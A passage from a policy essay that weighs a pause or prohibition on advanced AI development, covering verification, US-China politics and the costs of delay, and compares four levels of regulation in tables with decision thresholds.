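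Supporters can add that a ban gets harder to enforce every year, because dangerous training still needs large, visible data centres and better methods will shrink them. The public may also be ready for a ban. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast and only 8 percent think too slowly.

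### The case against prohibition

Opponents argue that if advanced AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, a needless ten-year ban would cause an enormous number of deaths, which lifting the ban could not undo. The ban might also never end. Some scientists will always disagree, so a government that wanted to keep the ban could always deny that there was a consensus. Researchers barred from building more capable systems may also be unable to learn how to make them safe, so the ban could prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

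A ban also depends on the least willing country complying. *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that its economic and military value is huge, and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. If democracies stopped and an authoritarian government secretly continued, superintelligence would still be built, but by people who had broken the agreement and faced less outside scrutiny. A unilateral pause as a gesture of good faith has the same weakness. Anthropic said in June that if one company paused, it would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

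Stopping also doesn't guarantee a safer restart. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting and later resuming from a worse position looks like a "blunder". Chips would keep improving, people on secret projects would keep learning, and the most careful developers might have lost their staff and influence. Opponents can also point out that most people who tell pollsters AI is moving too fast have not been asked to accept decades of inspections or to give up a treatment that might have saved a relative. Opponents would choose measures that governments can tighten or relax as evidence arrives.

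### Judging the pause

Both cases include deaths that no amendment could reverse, so irreversibility alone can't decide between them. The two sides' disagreement about how long safety research needs is more useful for deciding. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers now have models capable enough to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since studying the models of that time was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Lifland does not believe anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

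If Amodei is right, governments need the ability to slow AI development for a limited time, and an open-ended prohibition would risk too much lock-in. If Lifland is right, a year's delay only moves the danger to the following year. Researchers could have some evidence on this fairly soon, because they can measure how much safer each year's work makes new models. But they may not have evidence that a superintelligent system is safe until someone builds one.

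Inspectors could confirm today that a known data centre had switched off, but they couldn't rule out hidden ones. Political agreement is further away. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi was more measured and said that AI must develop under human control, but that falls well short of agreeing to stop.

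For now, the analysis favours preparing for a pause without making a binding commitment to one. Governments should register chips, train inspectors, agree on the trigger and draft the text, including a procedure for ending the pause. If there were good evidence that two more years of safety research would leave most of the danger in place, governments should instead seek a long prohibition immediately, even though neither Washington nor Beijing would sign one today.

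### The four levels compared

| | Ban on dangerous uses | Testing before release | Speed limit | Pause or prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistaken rule | Small, if it spares ordinary biology | Models arrive weeks late | Slower medical and economic gains | Years of lost benefits |
| Difficulty of withdrawing it | High, but rarely a problem | Low, if tests are in an annex | Moderate; a rival may block changes | High; the ban may prevent the evidence needed to lift it |
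| What delay forecloses | Recall of open models that help make weapons | Warning before dangerous models spread | Time to make any other rule | In the worst case, every later choice |
| When evidence arrives | Months, but it is unlikely to change the decision | Months for abilities; unknown for hidden intentions | Months, mostly inside companies | Years, or only with the catastrophe |
| Can anyone check it today? | Public models yes, secret programmes no | Mostly, for released models | Not in a rival's laboratories | Known sites yes, hidden sites no |
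| Would rivals sign? | Probably | Possibly, if each tests its own models | Not without something for the follower | Not now |
| Favoured action | Bind now | Bind now; create the global body later | Limit at home for a fixed time; prepare abroad | Prepare |
| Fact that would change it | Safeguards block much medical research | Many dangerous models pass | Both sides accept a tested way to check | Two more years of safety research would achieve little |

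The ban on dangerous uses is the least sensitive to disagreement. The two advisers described earlier, who put the chance of danger at 2 and 40 percent, would both sign it, since both estimates are above the 1.3 percent threshold. They could also both support testing, because it would help show which is right.

People who agree about the danger may still disagree about when to sign the speed limit, because they differ on how likely China is to cheat undetected. Someone who thinks that delay would put the limit out of reach and that the probability of such cheating is 5 percent should sign now, while someone who puts it at 30 percent should first build the means to check. Neither figure is unreasonable, since no country has ever tried to hide automated research from inspectors.

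For a prohibition, the answer can depend on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. Suppose both countries would comply and a needless prohibition cost five times as much as the needless rule in the original example, or 20 at first and 100 later. The other inputs stay the same, except for the later loss if a needed prohibition is missing:

| Later loss if a needed prohibition is missing | Binding is better if danger is more likely than | Adviser at 2% | Adviser at 40% |
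|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | Wait | Wait |
| 1,000 | 12% | Wait | Bind |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | Bind | Bind |

A minister who counts only people alive today might choose the first or second row, while one who gives full weight to every future generation would choose the third or go beyond it. They could give their negotiators opposite instructions even if they accepted the same evidence about AI.
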